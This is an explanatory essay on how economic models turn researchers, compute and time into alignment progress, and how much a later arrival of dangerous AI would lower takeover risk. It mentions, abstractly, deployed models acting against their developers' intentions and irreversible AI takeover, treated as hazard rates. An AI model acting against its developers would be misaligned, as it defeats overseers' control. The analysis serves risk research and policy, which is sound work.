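# How models turn researchers, compute and time into alignment progress, and what a later AI arrival date buys

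## What goes into a model of alignment progress and what comes out

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also includes interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and testing models for dangerous behavior. The main worry in the field is that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems far more capable than today's. Forecasters disagree widely about how likely that is. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a worked example that puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if companies develop AI at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares this with lower estimates, including 25 percent by 2100 from the forecasting team Samotsvety and medians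 of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

Any such figure depends in part on how much alignment research its author expects before dangerous systems arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10 percent for this century already assumes a serious effort to reduce the danger. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to remove that assumption. He guessed 50 percent if superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field) had arrived in 2022, when alignment researchers had done only limited work, and perhaps 90 percent or more if nobody had done any. So the risk depends on how fast alignment research advances relative to AI capability. Twenty years of work at a modest pace might be enough where two years at the same pace would not.

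This comparison has become a policy question. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Extra time lowers the danger only if researchers use it to make AI safer, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) calculates how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, given that they could die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The answer depends heavily on the rate of safety progress. In most of the paper's cases, the calculation favors an early launch if progress is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary, or very slow, because a long wait barely helps. The longest waits come at intermediate-to-slow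 rates.

### The production function

A production function is a formula that gives the output of some process as a function of its inputs. A steel mill turns ore, labor and furnaces into steel; *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats AI research in the same way, with capital and labor as inputs and new knowledge as output. For alignment research a general version reads:

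dS/dt = σ · L^λ · C^α

S is safety knowledge, the alignment progress accumulated so far, and dS/dt is the amount that research adds to it per month. L is the number of researchers, and C is the compute they use, meaning the processing power of specialized chips. If both inputs are measured relative to a reference level, such as today's, then L and C both start at 1, and σ, the safety productivity, is the knowledge that one month of research adds at that level. The exponent λ, the returns to labor, sets how strongly the rate of progress responds to the number of researchers, and α does the same for compute. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the input doubles the rate. At 0.5, doubling it raises the rate by about 41 percent (a factor of √2), and at 0 the input has no effect.

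Economists call this multiplied form Cobb-Douglas. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) applies it to deep learning, with scientists, compute and the existing stock of ideas as the three factors. Researchers and compute can each make up for a shortage of the other. For example, if λ and α are both 0.5, a field that loses half its researchers keeps its pace by doubling its compute. But progress stops if either input falls to zero.

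Some published models of safety research do not have those consequences. Gan's equation has no term for researchers, and progress in it depends on the share of a lab's compute that goes to safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same rule. In that paper, half of normal learning continues without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Quadrupling the normal safety share therefore makes learning 1.5 times as fast, whereas quadrupling compute in the general equation with α at 0.5 would make it twice as fast.

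Safety knowledge is a stock, and research is the flow that adds to it. Suppose σ is 0.02 a month, λ is 0.5 and inputs stay at their reference level. The stock then grows by 0.24 in a year. If the field doubles its researchers, the flow rises to 0.028 a month and the stock grows by 0.34 in a year. To add 0.48, the field could either quadruple its researchers for one year or keep its original staff for two.

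In this equation, adding researchers has diminishing returns but adding time does not, because the second year adds exactly as much as the first. At λ = 1 this difference disappears, and doubling the staff is as good as doubling the time. An equation of this form with λ below 1 therefore favors a later arrival date over more hiring, even without any evidence about alignment research.

Returns can also diminish over the years, as a field uses up its easier ideas. λ describes a different effect, crowding within a given month, when researchers duplicate one another's work or cannot divide it further (economists call this "stepping on toes"). The standard equation for research in growth economics, due to Charles Jones, includes both effects. In the form given in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the level of technology A grows at the proportional rate θ · A^(−β) ·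 I^λ, where I is research input, θ is a constant, and a positive β means that each further percentage gain gets harder as A rises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With that λ, doubling the researchers raises the rate of progress by 68 percent at first, and the advantage then shrinks as technology improves.

Gan's baseline has no equivalent of β. It holds σ constant, so the hundredth month of research at given inputs adds as much knowledge as the first. McAleese reasoned informally that running out of easy problems would make risk fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Growth in the number of researchers would have the opposite effect, and so would the increasing relevance of their work as the design of the first superintelligence became clearer. He guessed that these effects roughly cancel, so that risk falls in a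 straight line.

Data from other fields are of limited help. Erdil and colleagues, who studied economy-wide productivity, computer chess and other software, warn that measures of research input often fail to explain progress significantly better than a baseline with λ set to zero. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. For a chess engine, the input might be the people working on leading chess programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one. Alignment presents the same choice, and the boundary between safety research and ordinary AI research is at least as blurred.

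### From hazard to probability

The production function yields knowledge, while a risk estimate is a probability. Hazard connects the two. It is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet, and in most of the models discussed here safety knowledge enters as a factor that scales it down. Over a very short interval, the chance of catastrophe is the hazard times the length of the interval. The chance of getting through many such intervals in a row is the product of the chances of getting through each. As the intervals shrink, that product approaches e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

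P = 1 − e^(−H)

In Gan's simple example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes H = 0.12, and P is about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the later months' hazard applies only if the earlier months passed safely. The formula can also be solved for H. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe leaves a one-quarter chance of survival, so e^(−H) = 1/4 and H = ln 4, about 1.386. H can exceed 1 because it is a sum of rates. The monthly hazard can exceed 1 too. A rate of 1.2 a month, held for a month, means about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within that month.

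The curve in this formula has a large effect on any answer stated in percentage points. Suppose that alignment research cuts the hazard by half throughout:

| Probability before | H before | H after | Probability after | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.605 | 2.303 | 90% | 9 |
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.693 | 50% | 25 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.144 | 13.4% | 11.6 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 5.1% | 4.9 |

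Halving the hazard nearly halves the probability of catastrophe when the starting risk is low, but leaves catastrophe likely when the starting risk is very high. The fall in percentage points equals the square root of the survival chance minus the survival chance itself, which is largest when the survival chance is 25 percent. A model that starts from a 75 percent risk therefore shows the largest fall, to 50 percent. The same research, with the same effect on hazard, lowers the risk by less than half as many points in a model that starts from 25 percent.

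### State hazard and step hazard

McAleese, drawing on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes danger that builds up over time from danger that comes with a particular change. His example of the first is an asteroid strike, because each year that humanity has no defense adds a little more risk. His example of the second is the creation of the first superintelligence, where the risk is concentrated around that event, however long people waited beforehand.

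Gan applies the same split within AI development. State hazard accrues per month at a capability level, because a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. Step hazard accrues per unit of capability gained, because each stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard. If a developer takes 12 months to cross some range of capability, at a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.2, the total hazard H is 0.32 and the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent. If the same crossing takes 24 months, the state hazard doubles and the step hazard stays the same, so H rises to 0.44 and the probability to 36 percent. The slower crossing is safer only if research in the extra year cuts H from 0.44 to below 0.32, a reduction of more than about 27 percent. A year spent waiting with weak models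 also adds much less state hazard than a year with strong ones.

### The question, and the order of work

The finished model should yield one number, the amount by which the probability of catastrophe falls if AI arrives a year later. This is the value of a one-year delay. More generally, if P(T) is the modeled probability of catastrophe when AI reaches the dangerous capability level at date T, the value of a delay of D months is P(T) − P(T + D). A negative value means that delay increases the probability of catastrophe.

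With the invented numbers above, a year adds 0.24 to safety knowledge. If knowledge scales hazard by e^(−S), this multiplies later hazard by 0.79. The year then lowers a probability of 75 percent to about 66 percent, a gain of 9 points, and a probability of 10 percent to about 8 percent, a gain of 2. Neither gain accounts for any danger during the year of waiting. McAleese estimated, without an equation, that each year of delay lowers the risk by about one percentage point. This matches his guess that the alignment problem would take some 50 years to solve from a starting risk of 50 percent. He called the estimate very uncertain.

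The modeler also has to decide which dangers to count. McAleese put the combined yearly risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 percent, far too little to offset one percentage point of AI risk. Future technologies such as engineered pathogens worried him more, since Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8 percent this century, close to the figure for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect people against such threats, so delaying it could prolong their exposure. Under the rule in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the background rate of extinction. If launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background rate is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until launch risk falls to about 1 percent.

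The model's inputs are best chosen in order. The modeler first chooses a measure of alignment progress, because σ has no meaning until S has a unit, and then sets the returns to labor, λ. The next step is to choose how well compute can replace researchers and estimate how much of it safety research receives. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic figures that put safety at about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. The modeler then accounts for access to more capable models, which may raise σ and make a later month of research worth more than an earlier one. The last input is serial time, the calendar time that some research needs however many people or machines work on it. Once these inputs are set, the modeler can move the arrival date and calculate the change in P.

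The last step is to vary the assumptions, which is especially important in this field. For example, Gan fits both the hazard and the safety productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and says that the resulting numbers are implications of those judgments, not estimates.

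## Choosing how to measure alignment progress

Writers have used five measures of alignment progress: percentage points of risk removed per year, a proportional cut in hazard, the chance that researchers have solved a problem of unknown difficulty, the amount of safety work done relative to the amount required, which rises with capability, and the share removed of the risk that research can reduce. Without data, each measure rests on an argument about what kind of problem alignment is.

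### Percentage points per year

McAleese uses the simplest form, a straight line:

P(t) = P₀ − r · t

P₀ is the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrived now, t is the number of further years of research, and r is the number of percentage points by which each year reduces that probability, which McAleese estimates at about one. McAleese guesses that the influences on the rate of progress cancel out, and notes that even uneven progress has an average rate. But any curve has an average rate, and an average over 50 years can't be used to predict whether next year will bring more or less progress than that. A straight line is still good enough for McAleese's comparison, which needed only the right order of magnitude because the other risks in it differ from one another by several orders of magnitude.

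The straight line is less suitable for anything finer. Starting from 50 percent and falling one percentage point a year, it reaches zero after 50 years and minus 10 percent after 60. A modeler can stop it at zero, or at 1 in 1,000, the level at which McAleese would call the problem solved. But even before that point, the line implies that each year of research removes a larger share of the remaining hazard than the year before. Lowering a probability from 50 to 49 percent takes a 2.9 percent cut in hazard, while lowering it from 2 to 1 percent takes a cut of about half, so the share removed in the 49th year is more than 17 times as large as in the first. This fits poorly with the idea that researchers solve the easier problems first.

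### A proportional cut in hazard

Gan and *Agreements Have a Clock* measure progress by its effect on hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced model, from 0 for an AI that fully automates software engineering to 1 for an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The functions h(F) and k(F) give the state hazard and the step hazard before any safety research. Safety research scales both down by the factor e^(−S), so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both hazards, and adding 4.05 divides them by about 57.

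Under this measure, risk never falls below zero. An addition to S of a given size cuts risk by the same proportion whenever it comes, so the modeler can add up the output of many months. The measure would be exactly right if safety methods worked independently. For example, if one method prevents half of all dangerous failures and an unrelated one prevents half of the remainder, a quarter are left. Two methods that catch the same failures would prevent fewer in total, and S would overstate the protection.

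Gan bases the size of σ on a judgment by the AI Futures Project about a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The project guessed that this regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause in capability growth at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The year of waiting adds 0.018, which leaves 0.493 for everything after the pause, compared with 1.386 without a pause. The pause must therefore multiply later hazard by about 0.36, which takes an S of 1.03, or 0.086 a month. Each month of research then removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

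Gan calls the 12-month pause a modeling assumption. If the regime corresponded to an 18-month pause instead, the same calculation would give a σ of about 0.058 a month, a third less.

The weakness of the proportional form is that research never brings the risk to zero. At Gan's rate, lowering a 75 percent risk to 1 in 1,000 by extra research before the dangerous period would take about 84 months, and every further tenfold reduction would take another 27. If a proportional model starts at a 50 percent risk and removes one percentage point in the first year, as McAleese's line does, the risk is still 15 percent after 50 years and 11 percent after 60. The proportional form is wrong if alignment has a clean solution that researchers find once and then apply with little effort.

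Gan's companion paper on compute allocation also assumes that knowledge reduces state hazard and step hazard in the same proportion. Some research would plausibly reduce one more than the other. Better monitoring of deployed models, for instance, would reduce the monthly danger of running them but might do little about the danger of training a stronger one. A modeler who thinks the difference matters can give each hazard its own stock of knowledge, but this requires a second σ that nobody has measured.

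### Knowledge that loses value

Multiplying hazard by e^(−S) means assuming that knowledge gained on weak models protects equally well against stronger ones. In Gan's baseline, the 12-month pause happens while models are at their weakest, but three quarters of the hazard at full speed comes after capability has passed the halfway point. The benefit of the pause therefore depends heavily on this assumption, because nearly all of it comes from applying old knowledge to new systems.

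There are good reasons to doubt that alignment research transfers so well. McAleese notes that researchers who experiment on the wrong kind of AI architecture may produce work with little relevance to the first superintelligence, although some alignment research does not depend on architecture. A change in the dominant method of building AI could also make earlier safety work less useful.

Gan represents the problem by letting the stock depreciate as capability rises:

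dS/dt = σ · y − d · (dF/dt) · S

The multiplier y is 1 at the usual safety share and rises with that share. The second term is the loss, and the constant d sets its size. After a capability gain of ΔF, knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−d·ΔF) of its value, so at d = ln 2 half remains when capability rises from F = 0 to F = 1. Partial transfer and depreciation are the same thing in this model. The loss depends on how much capability rises, not on how much time passes, so knowledge loses no value during a pause.

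Halving the stock S from 2 to 1 makes the hazard 2.7 times as high, because the factor that multiplies it rises from 0.135 to 0.37. The larger the stock, the larger the factor by which a given fractional loss raises the hazard.

Depreciation can also exceed what research adds. In Gan's scenario, the upper half of the capability range takes only the last 3 months at full speed. With d = ln 2, the stock loses an average of about 12 percent of its value a month over that period. A lab with a stock of 1 would lose about 0.12 a month while its usual research added 0.086, so its protection would shrink.

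Gan simulates a 12-month pause in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety. If the lab starts the pause immediately, the probability of catastrophe, which is 75 percent without it, falls by 60 percentage points when all safety knowledge transfers to more capable models and by 44 points when half does. The transfer rate is illustrative because no estimate is available. Researchers could get some evidence by applying safety methods developed on one generation of models to the next, without further work, and recording how much of their effect remains.

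### A problem of unknown difficulty

The measures above give credit for partial progress, but some research problems don't work that way. Nine tenths of a proof, for example, may be worth nothing. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to model such problems in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His examples include fusion power and writing a concrete description of human values. The latter is close to part of the alignment problem.

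He supposes that each problem has a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it. Researchers make no useful progress until they have spent D, at which point they solve the problem completely. They do not know D, and for the hardest problems they do not know its order of magnitude. For those problems, they have little reason to think that D lies between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years rather than between 10,000 and 100,000. A simple way to express this uncertainty is to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, from a lowest plausible value x to a highest plausible value y.

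Logarithmic returns follow in a few steps. On the scale of natural logarithms, the range has width ln y − ln x, which equals ln(y/x). The total probability is 1, so the probability per unit of width is 1/ln(y/x). The chance that an effort z is enough is the probability lying between x and z, or the width ln(z/x) times that density:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling the effort adds ln 2 to the numerator for any z, so each doubling raises the chance of success by the same amount, ln 2 / ln(y/x). If D lies between 1,000 and 100,000 researcher-years, y/x is 100 and each doubling adds ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15 percentage points. The chance of success is 15 percent at 2,000 researcher-years, 50 percent at 10,000 and 85 percent at 50,000. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000, with a fiftieth of the extra effort.

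The result depends heavily on the range. Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test for real ignorance about difficulty: no tenfold interval should hold more than 30 percent of the probability. Each tenfold interval in the example holds 50 percent, so it describes someone who knows a good deal about the difficulty. To pass the test, the range would have to span a factor of at least about 2,150, and each doubling would then add at most 9 percentage points.

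If researchers have spent z without success, they also learn that D is greater than z. After 10,000 researcher-years with no solution, D must lie between 10,000 and 100,000, and the next doubling of effort has a 30 percent chance of success. But this update is valid only if researchers would have recognized a solution. Recognizing one is hard in alignment, because a method might work on every system available for testing and fail on a more capable one.

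Cotton-Barratt describes several cases in which the even spread is wrong. If a project includes a predictable chore that requires 1,000 units of effort, no smaller effort can succeed, and much of the probability may lie just above that figure. If researchers already know a slow method that would certainly work at 100,000 units, there is a spike of probability there. The problem might also be impossible, so the whole curve must be multiplied by the probability that a solution exists. If that probability is 80 percent, the 15 percentage points in the example become 12.

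In the all-or-nothing threshold model, partial progress doesn't reduce risk. If D turns out to be 100,000 researcher-years, a field that stops at 90,000 leaves the risk as high as if it had never started. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt replaces the single problem with a field of many, whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and whose benefits are unrelated to difficulty. There are about as many problems between 10 and 100 units of difficulty as between 100 and 1,000, so solving either group gives about the same total benefit, but the second takes ten times as much work. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, returns are therefore again roughly logarithmic. Researchers gain these benefits as they solve each problem, whereas with a single threshold only the expected benefit rises smoothly.

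He also tried a case where researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, they solve 16 with 200 units of effort, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000. Under strictly logarithmic returns, the marginal benefit would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but here it falls by a factor of only 1.4.

The modeler has to decide whether to treat alignment as one problem or many. A model that treats it as many fails if one discovery matters far more than the rest, and Cotton-Barratt assumes this isn't the case. He also warns that a single sub-question can account for essentially all the difficulty of a larger question, so that progress on the others helps very little.

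Logarithmic returns are also a better argument for McAleese's straight line than cancellation. If cumulative effort grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and so does the chance of success. In the example, effort growing at 25 percent a year would add almost 5 percentage points a year to the chance of success for about 20 years. The line then ends because effort has covered the whole range of possible difficulties, so the risk does not go below zero.

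Cotton-Barratt cites some evidence for this pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also been roughly linear in time, despite exponentially growing spending, though it is unclear how much of that comes from companies using up the easy ideas. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to scientific fields with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in new ones. Alignment is a new field, so its returns may fall off more slowly than the logarithm implies, if the number of first-rate contributors is a fair proxy for progress.

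### A requirement that rises with capability

Safety research does not have a fixed target if the systems it protects keep changing. The safety tax is the extra cost of building a system safely, relative to the cost of building it at all. In its usual form it is a single percentage. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, lets it vary with capability. For each capability level C there is a required safety level S_req(C), and a system is safe if

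S ≥ S_req(C)

He measures both quantities by the work that has gone into them, in dollars or researcher-months, and the tax at capability level C is S_req(C)/C. Suppose a developer has put 100 units into capability and needs 5 units of safety work, a tax of 5 percent. At 1,000 units of capability, the requirement might be 300, a tax of 30 percent. A developer that had always put 10 percent as much work into safety as into capability would be safe at 100 units but 200 units short at 1,000.

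The shape of the requirement curve depends on the type of problem. For what Cotton-Barratt calls a once-and-done problem, the curve flattens after researchers find a solution. Fire-resistant building materials, for example, also work for buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. For an ongoing problem, such as computer security, the curve keeps rising because each advance in the technology opens new ways to attack it. Many real problems combine the two, requiring one large solution and then a smaller amount of work indefinitely.

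Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak in the middle of a technology's development. Weak systems need little protection. As systems become more capable, developers have to fund safety research as well as the running cost of safety. Once the technology is fully mature, the research is finished and only the running cost remains. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether companies and governments can coordinate to pay the tax. Coordination should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, but would have to be very serious if safety at the peak needs 1,000 times as much investment as capability. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come with mildly to moderately superintelligent systems.

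Part of the safety tax may be smaller than it looks. According to *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, developers could reserve expensive, specialized agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 1 percent of equally sized tasks needed an agent that cost ten times as much to run, total running costs would rise by only 9 percent. This approach would not reduce the cost of the research needed to build a safe agent. Cotton-Barratt's measure combines running and research costs, which he acknowledges is untidy.

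A strict requirement has the same defect as the threshold, because a developer just below the line gets no credit for its work. To fix this, Cotton-Barratt draws a curve for each level of risk that a society might tolerate. The curves lie close together when people understand a problem well and far apart when they don't know how hard it is, as perhaps with AI. When the curves are far apart, extra safety work reduces risk gradually.

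Gan's model contains one such family. If a regulator caps the monthly hazard at c, a model at capability F needs safety knowledge of at least S_req(F) = ln[h(F)/c] wherever h(F) exceeds c. Gan's cap is 0.0492 a month across three companies. The starting model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so it needs no safety knowledge. The final model's state hazard is 2.82 a month, which requires an S of 4.05, about four times what a year of research at the usual share provides. If capability is still advancing at full pace at that point, step hazard doubles the total and the requirement rises to 4.74.

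In this model, the requirement rises because stronger models are more dangerous, while existing knowledge keeps its full proportional effect. In computer security, existing knowledge also goes out of date. Modeling an alignment problem of that type requires both the rising h(F) and the depreciation term.

Measuring safety in units of work makes diminishing returns harder to see. Defining S as the number of researcher-months spent makes the production function trivial, and all the questions about diminishing returns become questions about the shape of S_req, a curve nobody has estimated for AI.

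### A floor that research cannot remove

Research might also be unable to remove some of the danger, however long it continues. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds this into an economic model of how much a country should spend against AI risk. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the probability with no spending, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α is the effectiveness of the spending. The parameter φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove. With unlimited spending the second term disappears and the risk settles at (1 − φ)·δ₀.

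Jones sets δ₀, a one-time risk over the next decade or so, at 1 percent and φ at 0.5, so the risk cannot fall below 0.5 percent. He chooses α by assuming that a whole year of a country's output, spent on reducing the risk, would eliminate half of the removable part. These values are assumptions, and he reports results for a wide range around them.

The person in the model gives up consumption now for a better chance of living to enjoy the future. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. With the baseline numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output on reducing the risk every year for ten years. This removes two thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If spending could remove at most 20 percent of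 the risk, the best share would be 5.9 percent of output, and the total would fall only to 0.93 percent. If it could remove up to 80 percent, the best share would be 20.8 percent, and the total would fall to 0.39 percent. Jones also drew the parameters at random 10 million times, with φ anywhere from 0 to 1. The best share averaged 8.1 percent, and in a third of the draws it was zero.

The exponent αNx plays the same role as S, but it scales a probability rather than a hazard, and the two are almost the same at risks near 1 percent. Jones's model has no crowding effect and no separate role for time, so spending ten percent of output for ten years has exactly the same effect as spending all of output for one year. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether alignment research needs many years or only a large budget.

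The floor is the hardest of these parameters to defend with evidence. It might represent deliberate misuse, which research on making AI systems pursue their developers' goals would not prevent. But a modeler who sets φ too low will conclude that further work is useless when it is not, and past progress is little evidence of where the floor lies, because the curve looks much the same until it begins to flatten.

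A floor fits easily into a hazard model. The modeler splits the cumulative hazard into a part H_f that research cannot change and a part H_r that it can:

P = 1 − e^(−(H_f + H_r · e^(−S)))

If alignment research could not affect a fifth of the cumulative hazard behind the 75 percent estimate, it could not bring the probability below about 24 percent. Gan's baseline has no such floor, and the most protective policy simulated there leaves a 2 percent risk at the fitted productivity.

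## Setting the returns to more researchers

The returns to labor, λ, determine how far a field can make up for lost time by hiring. A field with half as many years needs twice as many people if λ = 1, and sixteen times as many if λ = 0.25. Nobody has measured λ for alignment research, so a modeler has to borrow a value from economics or from research on AI capability and then decide how far to trust it.

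### Two kinds of diminishing returns

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also expects crowding in AI research. Crowding is separate from the slowdown that occurs as a field uses up its easier ideas, because that slowdown would happen even if one person did all the research.

The Jones equation gives each effect its own factor:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

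The factor I^λ represents crowding, which depends only on the current amount of research, so the loss disappears if the field shrinks again. Ideas also get harder to find as the field advances, and the factor A^(−β) represents this effect. No change in staffing reverses it, because it depends only on how far the field has advanced. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, an estimate for the US economy, each doubling of the level of technology multiplies the research needed for a given percentage gain by 8.6.

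The best-known evidence for the second effect comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found research effort rising and productivity per researcher falling across a range of industries, products and firms.

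The equation carries over to safety knowledge if A stands for the factor by which research has divided the hazard. S is then the natural logarithm of A, and the equation becomes:

dS/dt = σ · L^λ · e^(−βS)

Gan's baseline assumes β = 0, which makes the last factor always 1. If β = 1 and research starts at Gan's fitted rate of 0.086 a month, the first year adds 0.71 to S and the second adds 0.41, whereas at β = 0 each year adds 1.03. After two years, the hazard is 33 percent of its original level if β = 1 and 13 percent if β = 0.

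### Trading people for time

The value of β does not affect the exchange rate between people and time. Multiplying both sides of the last equation by β·e^(βS) turns the left side into the rate of change of e^(βS):

d(e^(βS))/dt = β · σ · L^λ

So the field reaches any given S once it has accumulated a fixed total of L^λ multiplied by time. A larger β raises that total but doesn't change the rate at which more people can substitute for more months. Erdil and colleagues take the same step with the original equation and interpret research input as speeding up time.

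A team N times as large finishes the same work in N^(−λ) of the time. To do five years' work in four, the field needs N^λ = 5/4, which means 1.25^(1/λ) times as many researchers.

| λ | Time needed by a team four times as large | Team needed to do five years' work in four | Researcher-years used, if the original team used 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.25 times | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.56 times | 6.25 |
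| 0.25 | 71% | 2.44 times | 9.8 |

The third column also shows how many extra researchers a delay is worth. If a field of 1,000 researchers has four years left, a fifth year is worth as much as having 250 more researchers for all four years at λ = 1, about 560 more at λ = 0.5, and about 1,440 more at λ = 0.25.

If the number of researchers never changes, λ has no effect on the benefit of a later arrival date, because L stays at 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1. But if the number of researchers doubles every year, a fifth year adds 107 percent to the research done in the first four at λ = 1, 55 percent at λ = 0.5, 38 percent at λ = 0.25 and 25 percent at λ = 0. A low λ therefore makes a delay look better compared with hiring, but makes the extra year worth less if the field is growing anyway.

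### Estimates from the wider economy and from software

If research input and technology both grow at steady rates, the Jones equation implies that the ratio r = λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research input. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, so r is about 0.27. Many pairs of λ and β have the same ratio. The economy-wide β of 3.1 assumes that λ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes part of the fall in productivity per researcher to crowding by setting λ to 3/4, so its β is lower, at 2.4. Both pairs have a ratio of about 0.3.

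*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a published estimate of the ratio for software, about 1.25, and calculates the second exponent from an assumed λ. The paper's reason is that the most reliable estimates are usually of the ratio. Modelers who want to compare hiring with delay need λ itself, for which the evidence is weaker.

Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate λ and β separately in six fields. The table gives the best fit and its standard error for US productivity and chess, and the median and a 90 percent interval for the other four.

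| Field | Measure of research input | λ | Ratio λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 1.33 (error 0.82) | 0.25 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests run per day | 0.39 (error 0.08) | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.0) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.7) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.3) | 3.5 |
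| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.8) | 1.1 |

The US figures span 67 years, but research input and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so the data contain only about as much information for separating the two exponents as 3 independent observations. When the researchers refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, 6 produced a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. They could not rule out a λ of zero.

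The last four rows are weaker still, because each depends on a single measurement of progress over several years. Before seeing any data, the researchers assumed that λ had a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.08 to 12.7. For computer vision, the data narrowed that range only to 0.29–6.0, so a modeler learns very little about λ from that estimate.

Only chess gave a precise estimate. The data cover 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, and the amount of testing did not simply rise in parallel with it. A λ of 0.39 means that quadrupling the testing makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This estimate calls for caution because the input is the number of tests on a shared computing platform, which measures compute as much as people. Volunteers may also run more tests when the program is improving quickly, in which case part of the apparent effect of testing on progress would be an effect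 of progress on testing. The chess data also show that a ratio of growth rates can be badly misleading, since dividing Stockfish's growth by the growth in testing gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

Economists have also estimated λ by comparing countries and periods. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled many such studies and found an average λ of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labor, which is the relevant measure here. They also found some sign of publication bias (journals favoring certain results). At λ = 0.2, doing five years' work in four would take about three times as many people, and doing it in half the time would take 32 times as many.

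### Forethought's estimates for AI software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware once AI systems did all the research. It centers on r, the number of times software doubles in capacity each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

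In a simplified example from the study, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, compared with two months for the first doubling. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by the same multiple with each doubling, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

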